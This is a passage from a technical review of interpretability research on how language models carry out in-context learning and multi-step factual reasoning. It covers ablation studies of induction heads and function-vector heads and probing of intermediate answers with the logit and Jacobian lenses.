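The last row is a small example of composition, because the model has to classify a wolf as an animal and then find the symbol that stands for animals in this prompt. It can learn from training that a wolf is an animal, but it has to get the symbol from the prompt.

Song and colleagues removed the 50 heads with the highest induction scores on repeated random tokens. They set each head's attention weights to zero, so it wrote nothing to the residual stream. Llama2-7B has 1,024 heads in total. As a control, they removed 50 randomly chosen heads instead and repeated this with five random selections. They scored the name and classification tasks as multiple choice, so guessing would score 1/2 and 1/3, respectively.

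Each task had 100 prompts. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

or 4 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

With all their heads intact, the models did reasonably well on the symbolic prompts. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy on these prompts much more than removing random heads, but accuracy on ordinary name and classification prompts was very robust to the same removal. On fuzzy copying, accuracy fell consistently as more induction heads were removed from the Pythia models, which range from 36 million to 7 billion parameters. The two smallest have only 48 heads in total, so removing a given number of heads damages their architecture far more than that of the largest, which has 1,024.

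Song and colleagues suggest that models answer ordinary prompts from memorised facts, and that symbolic prompts require them to combine those facts with copying.

### Memorised facts or a harder task?

This explanation is plausible for classification, since a model can complete "wolf is" with "animal" from general knowledge. It is much less plausible for names, because a model could not have learned in training whether Anna or Tom receives the ball, so it has to get the answer from the prompt in both versions.

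The model may still handle ordinary name prompts after the induction heads are removed because backup heads already do the same job or take over. Training text contains far more sentences about people than about characters called "@%", so models could easily have more ways to copy a name than a symbol. In that case, the induction heads may contribute to ordinary prompts too, even though removing them doesn't change the score.

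The symbolic task could also be harder. Suppose the induction heads add 2 to the log-odds of the right answer in both versions. If the log-odds are 4 for an ordinary prompt and 1.5 for a symbolic one, removing the heads leaves 2 and −0.5. The model still chooses the right name in the ordinary prompt but the wrong symbol in the symbolic one, although the heads contributed equally to both.

The random control doesn't rule this out. It shows that the effect on symbolic prompts depends on which 50 heads are removed, but most random heads may contribute little to either version. A better test would compare ordinary and symbolic prompts on which the intact model is equally confident. Song and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

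Symbols might also depend on induction heads simply because of how they are tokenized. A tokenizer may split "@%" into two tokens, and once the model has produced "@", an induction head can supply "%". Common English names are often single tokens and wouldn't need this step.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that the removed heads matter for the symbolic prompts. It is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use them for ordinary prompts, and weaker still that it relies on memorised facts instead.

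### Induction heads versus function-vector heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, the heads whose average outputs Todd and colleagues summed to make a vector for a task. They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on 19 tasks, using 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt.

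They replaced each of the heads' outputs with its average over the task prompts, which removes the information specific to each prompt but keeps any constant contribution that later layers depend on. Their conclusions held when they set the outputs to zero instead, so this choice is unlikely to explain any disagreement with Song and colleagues.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by each score and found no overlap in seven models and 5–15% overlap in the other five. But in most models, the top heads of each kind also scored around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other measure. Removing many induction heads will therefore probably remove some that also carry task information.

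To control for this, they removed induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads, and then did the opposite. They also used 26 tasks to find the function-vector heads and different tasks to test the effect of removing them.

Without this control, removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did, but less than removing function-vector heads. With the control, removing induction heads was about as harmful as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy, even when the top induction heads stayed in place. The difference between the effects of removing the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally.

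The comparison isn't entirely even, because researchers select function-vector heads by their effect on answers and induction heads only by where they attend. This makes it less surprising that removing function-vector heads affects prompts with examples more than removing induction heads does. Yin and Steinhardt select and test heads on separate tasks, so they don't reuse the selection data, but the two kinds of head are still selected differently.

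The results also conflict less with those of Song and colleagues than they appear to. Both groups found that large models can do without most of their induction heads on ordinary prompts with examples. Song and colleagues found large effects when the answer was an arbitrary symbol, which the model can get only from the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt used natural-language tasks, many of which have answers the model had already learned in training, such as a capital or an antonym.

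Song and colleagues didn't control for overlap, so some of their 50 heads may be function-vector heads. If those caused the drop, though, you would expect ordinary classification to get worse too, unless the model hardly needs the examples to classify a wolf as an animal. Removing only function-vector heads on the symbolic prompts would help settle whether they caused the drop.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

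Part of the older case for induction heads rests on a different measure. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference:

$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Here $L_t$ is the average prediction error at position *t*, so a larger value means that the model benefits more from a long context. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. Accuracy on tasks with examples showed the opposite pattern.

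A model that can copy from its context will predict the later tokens of a long text better, because long texts repeat names and phrases. The same model may still be unable to infer a new task from ten examples. Both abilities use the context, but we can't identify the heads needed for one by experimenting only on the other.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed from function-vector heads to induction heads.

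They conjecture that induction heads are a stepping stone towards function-vector heads. They also consider that these heads may do both jobs, and that their induction scores fall because they increasingly attend to other things. The conjecture doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never have high induction scores. And since task accuracy starts to improve when induction heads appear, long before function-vector heads are strong, researchers can't establish what depends on what by observation alone and have to change the training.

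### Adding copying to the training data

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with short copying exercises. In the forward version, each exercise was a span of 20 random tokens followed by the same span. In the backward version, the second span was reversed, and a balanced version mixed the two. The chance of inserting an exercise before each natural text started at 50% and fell steadily to zero by the end of training. Models of the same size used the same amount of compute.

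The exercises made almost no difference on 14 standard benchmarks. At 1 billion parameters, the best of the three versions scored 24.3 and the model trained only on natural text scored 24.2. On 19 simple tasks similar to those of Todd and colleagues, results were comparable in the smaller models, but the natural-text model was clearly better at 1 billion parameters.

Sabry and Belz conclude that strengthening the induction pattern isn't enough to improve in-context learning. The two smaller model sizes support this, because the exercises made induction heads appear in earlier layers and in slightly greater numbers but didn't consistently improve accuracy. The largest size fits the conclusion less well, because the model trained on natural text had both better results and more induction activity. It had 12 heads with a positive copying score among those examined, compared with 6 in the best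 model trained with exercises, and its early peaks were also higher.

The exercises also replaced some natural text in the training data. At every model size, models trained with them were worse at predicting ordinary text, which could have hidden a benefit from better copying.

Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest induction heads in each layer and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. The table gives the percentage change in each model's score on the 19 tasks:

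| Parameters | Natural text, induction heads removed | Natural text, random heads removed | Forward exercises, induction heads removed | Forward exercises, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing induction heads hurt every model more than removing random heads did, and hurt the models trained on natural text most. Sabry and Belz suggest that early exercises lead the model to develop several heads that can copy and serve as backups for each other. This explanation is reasonable, but they didn't identify the backups. The 17% improvement from removing random heads shows how noisy the scores are, so a difference such as −19.5% versus −14.5% should be interpreted cautiously.

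These removals didn't exclude function-vector heads, so they resemble Yin and Steinhardt's uncontrolled comparison, in which removing induction heads also did more damage than removing random heads.

### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tried the opposite approach. They trained two transformers with a billion parameters each on the same text, but for one they ignored prediction errors wherever the model could have found the right token by copying. For example, when "Eiffel Tower" appears for the second time in a text, the model gets no training signal for predicting "Tower" after "Eiffel". This excluded 31.7% of tokens from the loss. They call the method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once.

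The method greatly reduced copying. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the HAPAX model. A third model, whose training ignored the same number of tokens but at random positions, scored 93.5%, so the loss of training signal alone doesn't explain the difference. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads at some point put over 80% of their attention on the token to copy, compared with only one head in the HAPAX model.

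Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 tasks that require more than selecting a word from the query, such as translation or giving a country's capital. Each prompt had five examples. In some tasks, the right answer can still appear among the examples, because many people play the same sport and a review can only be positive or negative. They therefore repeated the tests with examples that never had the same answer as the query. These are some of the accuracies:

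| Task | Ordinary model | HAPAX model | Ordinary model, answer excluded | HAPAX model, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 29.6% | 42.3% | 30.7% | 42.3% |
| Past tense | 55.3% | 78.2% | 55.3% | 78.2% |
| Plural | 63.9% | 76.6% | 63.9% | 76.6% |
| Person's sport | 23.3% | 28.6% | 10.1% | 42.8% |
| Positive or negative review | 64.6% | 17.4% | 2.7% | 36.8% |
| Average of all 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

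The averages in the last two columns make the HAPAX model look better than it probably is. If a review is positive and the answer can't appear among the examples, all five examples have the label "negative". Someone who learned from those examples would reasonably answer "negative" again. The HAPAX model has an advantage because its training discourages repetition. Six of the ten heads that attended most strongly to the token to copy made that token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model.

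The tasks on capitals, past tenses and plurals are better evidence, because excluding the answer makes little or no difference to their results. The HAPAX model did better than the ordinary one on all three, so a model can learn to do such tasks from examples without first becoming good at copying.

Under the usual conditions, suppressing copying still reduced accuracy on reviews from 64.6% to 17.4%, and on sorting news articles by topic from 32.7% to 5.6%. In these tasks the model has to reuse a label from the examples, much as it has to reuse a symbol in Song and colleagues' classification task. Accuracy also fell sharply on tasks where the model must select a word from the query. When asked to repeat the first of three words, the ordinary model scored 94.9% and the HAPAX model 19.1%.

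The training experiment also tests the idea that induction heads help function-vector heads form. Şahin and colleagues report that function-vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model and still mattered for its answers. Under the exclusion test, both models began to learn the tasks at about the same time. These results suggest that function-vector heads don't need a strong induction stage first, though the weak matching that remained may still have helped.

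Some matching may remain because previous-token heads have other uses, such as reassembling words that the tokenizer has split. When Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of an early layer with a previous-token head into an untrained model, the highest induction score among the model's later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Even random weights can therefore produce a slight tendency towards matching once information about the previous token is available.

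A stricter version of HAPAX also ignored positions where the model could copy a very similar token, such as the same word with a space in front. It excluded 52.5% of the tokens. Average accuracy fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% with the answer excluded from the examples, both below the ordinary model's scores. The drop could come from less copying or from losing about half the training signal, and this version had no random control. The models are also small, and most of their scores are low, so larger models might behave differently.

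### Suppressing the copied answer

In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether disabling the attention heads that copy would make a model combine two rules correctly when it would otherwise copy an example. They used prompts with invented words. Each prompt defines an ending for each of four properties, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then shows the form for "big one", which ends in "-or-um", and the model has to produce the form for "big many". For the new word "wug", applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the nearest example gives "wug-or-um".

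Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of these two answers in 17 models. Six models strongly preferred the copied form, eight the composed form, and three were in between. Model size didn't determine the preference, since Pythia-12B copied while Qwen3-1.7B composed.

They then disabled the five heads that most directly favoured the copied answer. This made that answer less likely in several models, but the models still preferred it. Preventing the final position from attending to the misleading ending had a much larger effect, so the information must travel through more than five heads.

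In a training experiment on SmolLM2-360M, Yang and colleagues penalised ten such heads for attending to the misleading ending. The heads' attention to it fell almost to zero, but the model never produced the composed form. Models copied in this case because they couldn't build the right answer, and blocking the copied answer didn't give them that ability.

The same separation appears during ordinary training. Between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, the word "many" in the question began to influence OLMo-2-7B's choice between the answers more than the misleading ending did. The model didn't choose among four forms better than chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it couldn't write the right form without being given options until about 3.6 trillion. It had been able to recover each separate ending long before then, so that ability wasn't sufficient for combining them.

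### Copying concepts and variables

The heads removed so far were selected by how well they repeat identical tokens. Other heads may copy at a more abstract level. Olsson and colleagues had already suggested that induction heads might match similar items as well as identical ones. Fuzzy copying is a simple case of this.

Şahin and colleagues describe two kinds of attention head identified in other research. Concept induction heads, from *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), copy whole lexical units, such as words made of several tokens. Symbolic induction heads, from *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), work with abstract variables, so they could respond to a pattern such as "same, different, same" regardless of the words used. According to Yang and colleagues, copying tokens and copying concepts take separate routes through the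 model.

Models may copy tokens and concepts through separate heads, which could help explain Song and colleagues' results. A model that has lost its token-copying heads might still copy a name or the word "animal" as a concept, because each has a meaning. An arbitrary symbol has no meaning to copy, so the model would need the heads that the experiment removed. Şahin and colleagues found that concept heads still developed in the HAPAX model, which fits this explanation. But this remains a hypothesis until someone removes each kind of head, separately and together, on the ordinary and symbolic versions of the same prompts.

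Function-vector heads also remain to be explained. Copying a concept can supply an answer that is already in the prompt, but it can't produce "Cairo" from "Egypt", which requires the model to identify the task and find the answer in its weights. Different prompts may therefore require token copying, concept copying or task identification, and "in-context learning" is too broad a term for anyone to say which heads drive it.

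*In-Context Algebra* (2025) reports a related result from transformers trained on problems where the tokens are variables without fixed meanings. These models learned both ordinary induction-style copying and a "fuzzy" kind that uses commutativity. If the prompt has stated that *ab* = *c*, a model could reuse *c* as the answer to *ba*. The model is still copying, but the match depends on a rule of algebra rather than on identical sequences. A head that does this could easily score low on a test based on repeated random tokens.

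### Necessary heads and unknown mechanisms

If removing a group of heads harms performance much more than removing comparable random heads, the model depends on something in that group for the prompts tested. This is the case in Song and colleagues' symbolic tasks. The choice of comparison heads matters because heads in some layers may be more important than heads in others, whatever their function. The conclusion can also change substantially when some heads belong to both of the kinds being studied, as Yin and Steinhardt showed by controlling for this overlap.

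A small effect is harder to interpret. Suppose the correct answer has log-odds of −1 without two of the heads, and each head adds 3. With both heads, the log-odds are 5. Removing either one leaves 2, so the model still answers correctly and each head looks unnecessary. Removing both leaves −1, and the model answers incorrectly. Testing heads one at a time would miss this, and testing 50 together wouldn't show which two mattered.

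Removal also deletes a head's entire output, so it can't show which part later layers used. The drop on symbolic prompts would look the same whether the heads communicated through a common bridge subspace or separate ones. Song and colleagues' edits to the QK matrices are more relevant to that question. The drop also doesn't show that a model first represents "wolf" as an animal and then looks up the symbol for animals.

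## Two-step questions answered without written steps

To name the capital of the country where the Sydney Opera House stands, a person would probably think of Australia first and then of Canberra. A language model that has to answer immediately may go through the same steps in its layers, or it may have learned to go straight from the opera house to Canberra. In this example, the opera house is *x*, Australia is the intermediate answer f(x), and Canberra is the final answer g(f(x)). Both routes give the same answer, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which one it used.

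### Questions that an association can't answer

A model asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands could answer "Paris" without representing France, because texts about the tower often mention Paris. In 2024, Yang, Kassner and colleagues tried to exclude such cases in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* One type of question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name near "United States" often enough to guess the answer, so they left out questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training.

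In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers instead fine-tuned pretrained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asked questions that each required combining two facts. Nobody had written these combinations down for the models to memorise, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the model combined the facts itself. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was invented and the other was real. Pretrained models can therefore combine some facts without written steps, but learning a fact doesn't guarantee that they can use it this way. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), Karmim, Martí and colleagues found the same difficulty in small models they trained from scratch.

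Some newer models can answer questions that combine facts in unusual ways. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Without written steps, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. Few texts are likely to connect Tesla's death with the periodic table, so learned associations are unlikely to explain most of these answers.

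### The compositionality gap

A model may know that the opera house is in Australia and that Australia's capital is Canberra, and still get the combined question wrong. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) credits Press and colleagues with defining this as the compositionality gap:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{questions with both steps right but the combination wrong}}{\text{questions with both steps right}}$$

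Press and colleagues measured it in the GPT-3 family. Khandelwal and Pavlick, in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it in newer models on 18 tasks, including these:

| Steps | Example |
|---|---|
| Landmark, country, capital | Taq-i Kisra, Iraq, Baghdad |
| Film, director, year of birth | Cape Fear, Martin Scorsese, 1942 |
| Word, antonym, Spanish translation | bogus, authentic, auténtico |
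| Number, add 100, double | 922, 1022, 2044 |

They left out landmarks in capital cities, which removes the Eiffel Tower problem. Each prompt gave ten example inputs with their final answers, followed by a new input. The prompts never mentioned the intermediate answers or described the task.

In Llama 3 3B, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. How often the model got all the steps right on a task had no correlation with how often it also got the combination right. For a wider range of models, Khandelwal and Pavlick averaged the gap over four tasks:

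| Model | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, with reasoning | 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but the gains diminished, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama was no better than the 70-billion one. The two reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, so their results don't measure what a model can do in a single pass.

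These figures probably overstate how often models fail at composition itself, because the models also had to infer the task from ten examples. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added instructions such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with model size, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to eliminating it.

A gap also appears when the question names every relation. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used ordinary questions from the MQuAKE collection and counted how often a model answered all the separate steps correctly. From their counts, when Llama 3 8B got every step right, it still failed on 41% of the combined questions with two steps, 59% of those with three and 59% of those with four. The older GPT-J failed on 56%, 73% and 81%, respectively.

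### Looking for "Australia" between the layers

The simplest way to look for an intermediate answer is the logit lens, which uses the model's last matrix, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, to score every token from the hidden state after an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before its last matrix. If a model answers the opera house question in two steps, "Australia" should rise towards the top of the list in the middle layers, and "Canberra" should replace it later.

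Khandelwal and Pavlick measure how strongly the intermediate answer is present using its reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the word is first on the list, 0.5 when it is second and 0.1 when it is tenth. At each layer they take the highest value at any token from the query to the end of the prompt, and they use the peak across layers as an indication of the answer's presence. When a task's steps also work in the other order, they look for the intermediate answer from that order too. For example, a model could translate the antonym of "bogus" by translating "bogus" first and then finding the antonym of the translation.

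The analysis covered questions that Llama 3 3B answered correctly both in separate steps and combined. Twelve of the 18 tasks had at least ten such questions. Most questions fell into two groups, with 82% having a peak either below 0.1 or at least 0.5.

Khandelwal and Pavlick call processing compositional when the intermediate answer appears in the model's hidden states, and direct when it doesn't. Nearly every question asking for an antonym in Spanish looked compositional, with the English antonym appearing before its translation, while nearly every question about a director's year of birth looked direct. Adding 10 and doubling left different traces from adding 100 and doubling, even though the two tasks have the same structure.

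The kind of processing had little to do with accuracy, as the strength of the intermediate answer explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy across tasks (*r*² = 0.22). The intermediate answer was often present even when the final answer was wrong. This fits earlier findings, summarised in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, that later layers often fail to use an intermediate answer the model has retrieved. Biran and colleagues found in 2024 that models carry out the two steps in different layers and at different tokens. They corrected some failures by copying a hidden state from a later layer back to an earlier one, which gives the model more layers in which to use "Australia" after finding it.

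Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether the intermediate answer affects the output by patching hidden states between tasks that share a first step. For example, they took a hidden state from a prompt for the German translation of one word's antonym and inserted it into a prompt for the Spanish translation of another word's antonym. This made the Spanish translation of the first word's antonym more likely, although it was not the answer to either prompt. The hidden state must therefore have carried the antonym. But the German answer also became more likely, by a similar amount, so the patch carried more than the antonym. The effect was smaller for questions about companies, and in the arithmetic tasks the patch may have carried only the other prompt's final answer.

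### When one vector replaces two steps

Khandelwal and Pavlick suspected that the difference between tasks depends on how a model's vectors are arranged. For each task, they looked for a translation in the geometric sense, a single vector *v* that takes every input to its final answer:

$$u(y) \approx e(x) + v$$

Here $e(x)$ is the average embedding of the input's tokens, and $u(y)$ is the unembedding vector of the answer's first token. They fitted $v$ on 100 examples and measured the cosine similarity between the two sides on the remaining examples. Like the offset from "king" to "queen", $v$ is a difference between vectors, but it goes from the model's embedding matrix to its unembedding matrix.

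The intermediate answer was weaker on tasks that the translation fitted better (*r*² = 0.65). In four other Llama and OLMo models, *r*² was between 0.61 and 0.75. If Llama 3 3B already has a vector that leads from a film to its director's year of birth, finding the director first is less necessary.

You can see why from the algebra. Suppose that each step is a translation, so that adding *a* takes a landmark to its country and adding *b* takes a country to its capital. Then

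$$(x + a) + b = x + (a + b)$$

and a model can add the single vector $a+b$ without producing the country. The same is true of the more general linear maps that Hernandez and colleagues fitted to relations such as musicians and their instruments, since one linear map followed by another is again a linear map.

Linear structure alone is therefore not evidence that a model composes rules, because a linear relation between the opera house and Canberra can make composition unnecessary. This single relation would also be less useful than two separate rules. A model that had learned only the vector $a+b$ couldn't use it to find Australia's calling code, whereas a model that first finds Australia could use any fact it has learned about the country.

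The correlation (*r*² = 0.65) is weaker evidence than it appears. It is based on twelve tasks, three of which ask for an antonym in another language. When Khandelwal and Pavlick used a different decoding method, *r*² fell to 0.30. With general linear maps instead of vector translations, it averaged 0.53 across models. The cosine measure may also be high when a vector finds only the right kind of answer. If the vectors for years all lie close together, adding one fixed vector could move almost any film close to the right year without identifying its director. Finally, nobody tested whether changing the arrangement of the vectors changes the model's processing.

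### Moving a country from one problem to another

If a model represents Australia as a separate intermediate answer when it goes from Sydney to Canberra, you should be able to take that representation from one problem and use it in another. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) does this with Gemma-2-27B. The prompts list cities, universities or landmarks, each followed by its country's capital or calling code, but never name the country. In "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Shanghai," for example, the answer is Beijing. The model needs more examples than for one-step problems but reaches high accuracy with 20.

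Suppose one prompt pairs landmarks with calling codes and ends with the Sydney Opera House, so the answer is 61. A second prompt pairs cities with capitals and ends with Chicago, so the answer is Washington. The researchers save the output of a few attention heads at the last token of the first prompt and insert it at the last token of the second. If those heads carry the calling code, the model should favour 61. If they carry the country, Australia, it should favour Canberra, which is neither prompt's correct answer.

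The strongest effect came from heads 30 and 31 in layer 24, which the researchers patched together because Gemma's heads share keys and values in pairs. Heads 22 and 23 in layer 35 also mattered. The table shows how often the expected capital was among the model's ten most likely answers after patching:

| Taken from | Inserted into | Layers patched | Capital in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, calling code | City, capital | 24 | 73% |
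| University, calling code | Landmark, capital | 24 | 69% |
| City, calling code | Landmark, capital | 24 | 66% |
| City, calling code | University, capital | 24 and 35 | 64% |
| Landmark, calling code | University, capital | 24 and 35 | 59% |

In the first of these experiments, the expected capital became the most likely answer more than 40% of the time. Before patching, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

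One objection is that the heads may already carry "Canberra" when the prompt asks for a calling code. The researchers found that the model gave the capital a negligible probability on such prompts, which makes this less likely but doesn't exclude it, since a word can be present in layer 24 and disappear before the output.

Other heads, mostly in deeper layers, respond to the kind of answer the prompt requires. Their outputs were similar for all prompts with capitals as answers, even when the researchers shuffled the capitals so they no longer matched the cities. This suggests the model combines "Australia" with "capital" in its later layers. Feed-forward blocks had weaker effects, but the researchers tested them only at the last token. An earlier feed-forward block could have found the country at the landmark's tokens, with the heads in layer 24 only moving it to the end of the prompt.

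The transfer depended on the number of examples. With only two, patching layer 24 had little effect, although its heads already distinguished countries to some extent. The much smaller Gemma-2-2B had a weaker, noisier version of the same mechanism, and its accuracy ranged from 23% to 72% across the six kinds of problem. The researchers also found transfer in the 27-billion-parameter model on problems that connect products, founders and headquarters through an unnamed company. The six pairs of heads with the strongest effects there included both pairs from the geography problems.

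If the same representation of a country works in problems about both capitals and calling codes, it must be in a format that different later computations can use. Song and colleagues propose something similar for copying, but the Gemma experiments don't test whether the attention heads write to one low-dimensional subspace.

### Swapping intermediate answers in Claude

In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a larger test of intermediate answers in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many separate processes. The researchers argue that some of a model's vectors have a similar function.

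They find these vectors with the Jacobian lens. The logit lens treats a direction in a middle layer as if it meant the same thing in the last layer. The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final hidden states, averaged over 1,000 texts and over the current and later tokens:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

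Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Each vocabulary token also gets a direction at each layer, and the researchers can use two of these directions to swap one concept for another. In the question about the opera house, swapping "Australia" and "Canada" should change the answer from "Canberra" to "Ottawa".

One of their own prompts is a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in Claude's middle layers, though not in the prompt or the answer. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step prompts, such replacements made the expected new answer the most likely one in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

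The direction for "ant" might contain some of the answer "6". To check this, the researchers compared swapping the animals with swapping the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier, so the model uses the animal before it computes the number of legs.

They also estimated each intermediate answer's direction without the Jacobian lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that imply the same answer. They then split each direction into a part built from at most 25 Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The Jacobian-lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when they prevented the remainder from changing the Jacobian-lens part in later layers. Most of the difference between the hidden states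 for two intermediate answers therefore has little effect on the final answer.

Disabling the ten most active of these directions at each token, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected multiple-choice knowledge questions and grammar judgments. The two-step questions evidently depend on something that many simpler tasks don't require.

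### Final answers that appear first

If a model works through a question one step at a time, the result of each step should become readable in the same order. This happened in Opus 4.5 for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, where 21 reached the top of the Jacobian lens's list first, then 42, then 49.

Liu and colleagues found that answers became readable in a different order in longer factual questions. They inserted hidden states from GPT-J and Llama 3 8B into a separate prompt and recorded which entities the model then wrote about. For two-step questions in Llama 3, the intermediate answer became readable at the subject's last token (for example, the end of "Sydney Opera House") at layer 4.6 on average, and the final answer became readable at the end of the question at layer 10.1. With four steps, the first intermediate answer became readable at layer 5.6 and the final answer at layer 4.2.

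The final answer can't depend on an intermediate answer that the model hasn't found yet. Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once, and that later attention layers select from them. An early trace of the final answer might also be a guess based on association, which the model later confirms by going through the steps. Averages over many questions don't rule this out. Decoding from such early layers is also noisy, although the reversal for four-step questions in Llama 3 remained after the researchers filtered out doubtful results.

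### When no intermediate answer turns up

A decoder can miss an intermediate answer because it tests the wrong direction in the hidden state. Suppose a model represents Australia as (0, 1) in some layer, while the unembedding vector for "Australia" is (1, 0). Their dot product is zero, so this representation adds nothing to the logit lens's score for "Australia", but a later layer can still use the second coordinate to produce "Canberra". Failing to decode "Australia" therefore doesn't prove that the model produced "Canberra" without an intermediate step.

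Khandelwal and Pavlick look only for the first token of each answer, and the basic Jacobian lens also covers only single tokens, which makes names hard to detect. An English antonym is often one token, whereas "Martin Scorsese" takes several, and many other people are called Martin. The model may therefore seem to answer questions about directors in one step partly because these tools have more trouble finding a director. Anthropic's researchers had a similar difficulty with number words, where their exchanges often failed. The model may calculate with small numbers elsewhere, or its representation of them may not match the directions for the number tokens.

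In Anthropic's tests, the tuned lens, which learns a separate linear map for each layer to predict the model's output, tended to reveal the final answer but not the intermediate ones. Someone who used only that method could wrongly conclude that the model reached the final answer directly, without intermediate steps.

Removing a step would give better evidence for a direct route. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-step questions correctly after researchers removed the first fact. If a model still answers "Canberra" after losing the fact that the opera house is in Australia, it probably has another route to the answer. Researchers would still need to check that the edit removed the fact everywhere, and not only for the wording they tested.

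## Training small models on new combinations of functions

When researchers train a small model themselves, they know every combination of functions in its training data and can withhold the others for testing. They can then check whether a model that has learned f and g separately can also compute g(f(x)).

### What a sum of contributions can solve

The apple example treated a hidden state as a sum of contributions from separate concepts. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) prove that, in one class of models, a model with such representations can handle new combinations of familiar concepts on some tasks but not others.

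They study kernel models, in which the representation of the input is fixed and training adjusts only a final weighted sum. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square. On a new input, the output is then a sum of values, one for each part or combination of parts that occurred in training. For inputs with two parts, this means

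$$\text{trained pair: } f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + f_{12}(z_1, z_2) \qquad\qquad \text{new pair: } f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2)$$

The term $f_{12}$ lets the model fit any training data, but it contributes nothing to a pair the model hasn't seen.

Such a model can add hidden numbers. Suppose the symbols P, Q and Z stand for 3, 4 and 0. Training on P + Z = 3 and Z + Q = 4 can teach the model that P contributes 3 and Q contributes 4, which gives 7 for the new pair P + Q.

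The model can't solve a task in which it has to infer which items belong together. Let A, B and C form one group and D, E and F another. The output should be positive for two items from the same group and negative otherwise. Training shows that A matches B, B matches C, D matches E, and E matches F, while B doesn't match E. A person can infer that A matches C and D matches F, but that A doesn't match F and D doesn't match C. For a sum of separate contributions, however,

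$$f(A,C) + f(D,F) = f_1(A) + f_2(C) + f_1(D) + f_2(F) = f(A,F) + f(D,C)$$

The left side should be positive and the right side negative, so no set of values works.

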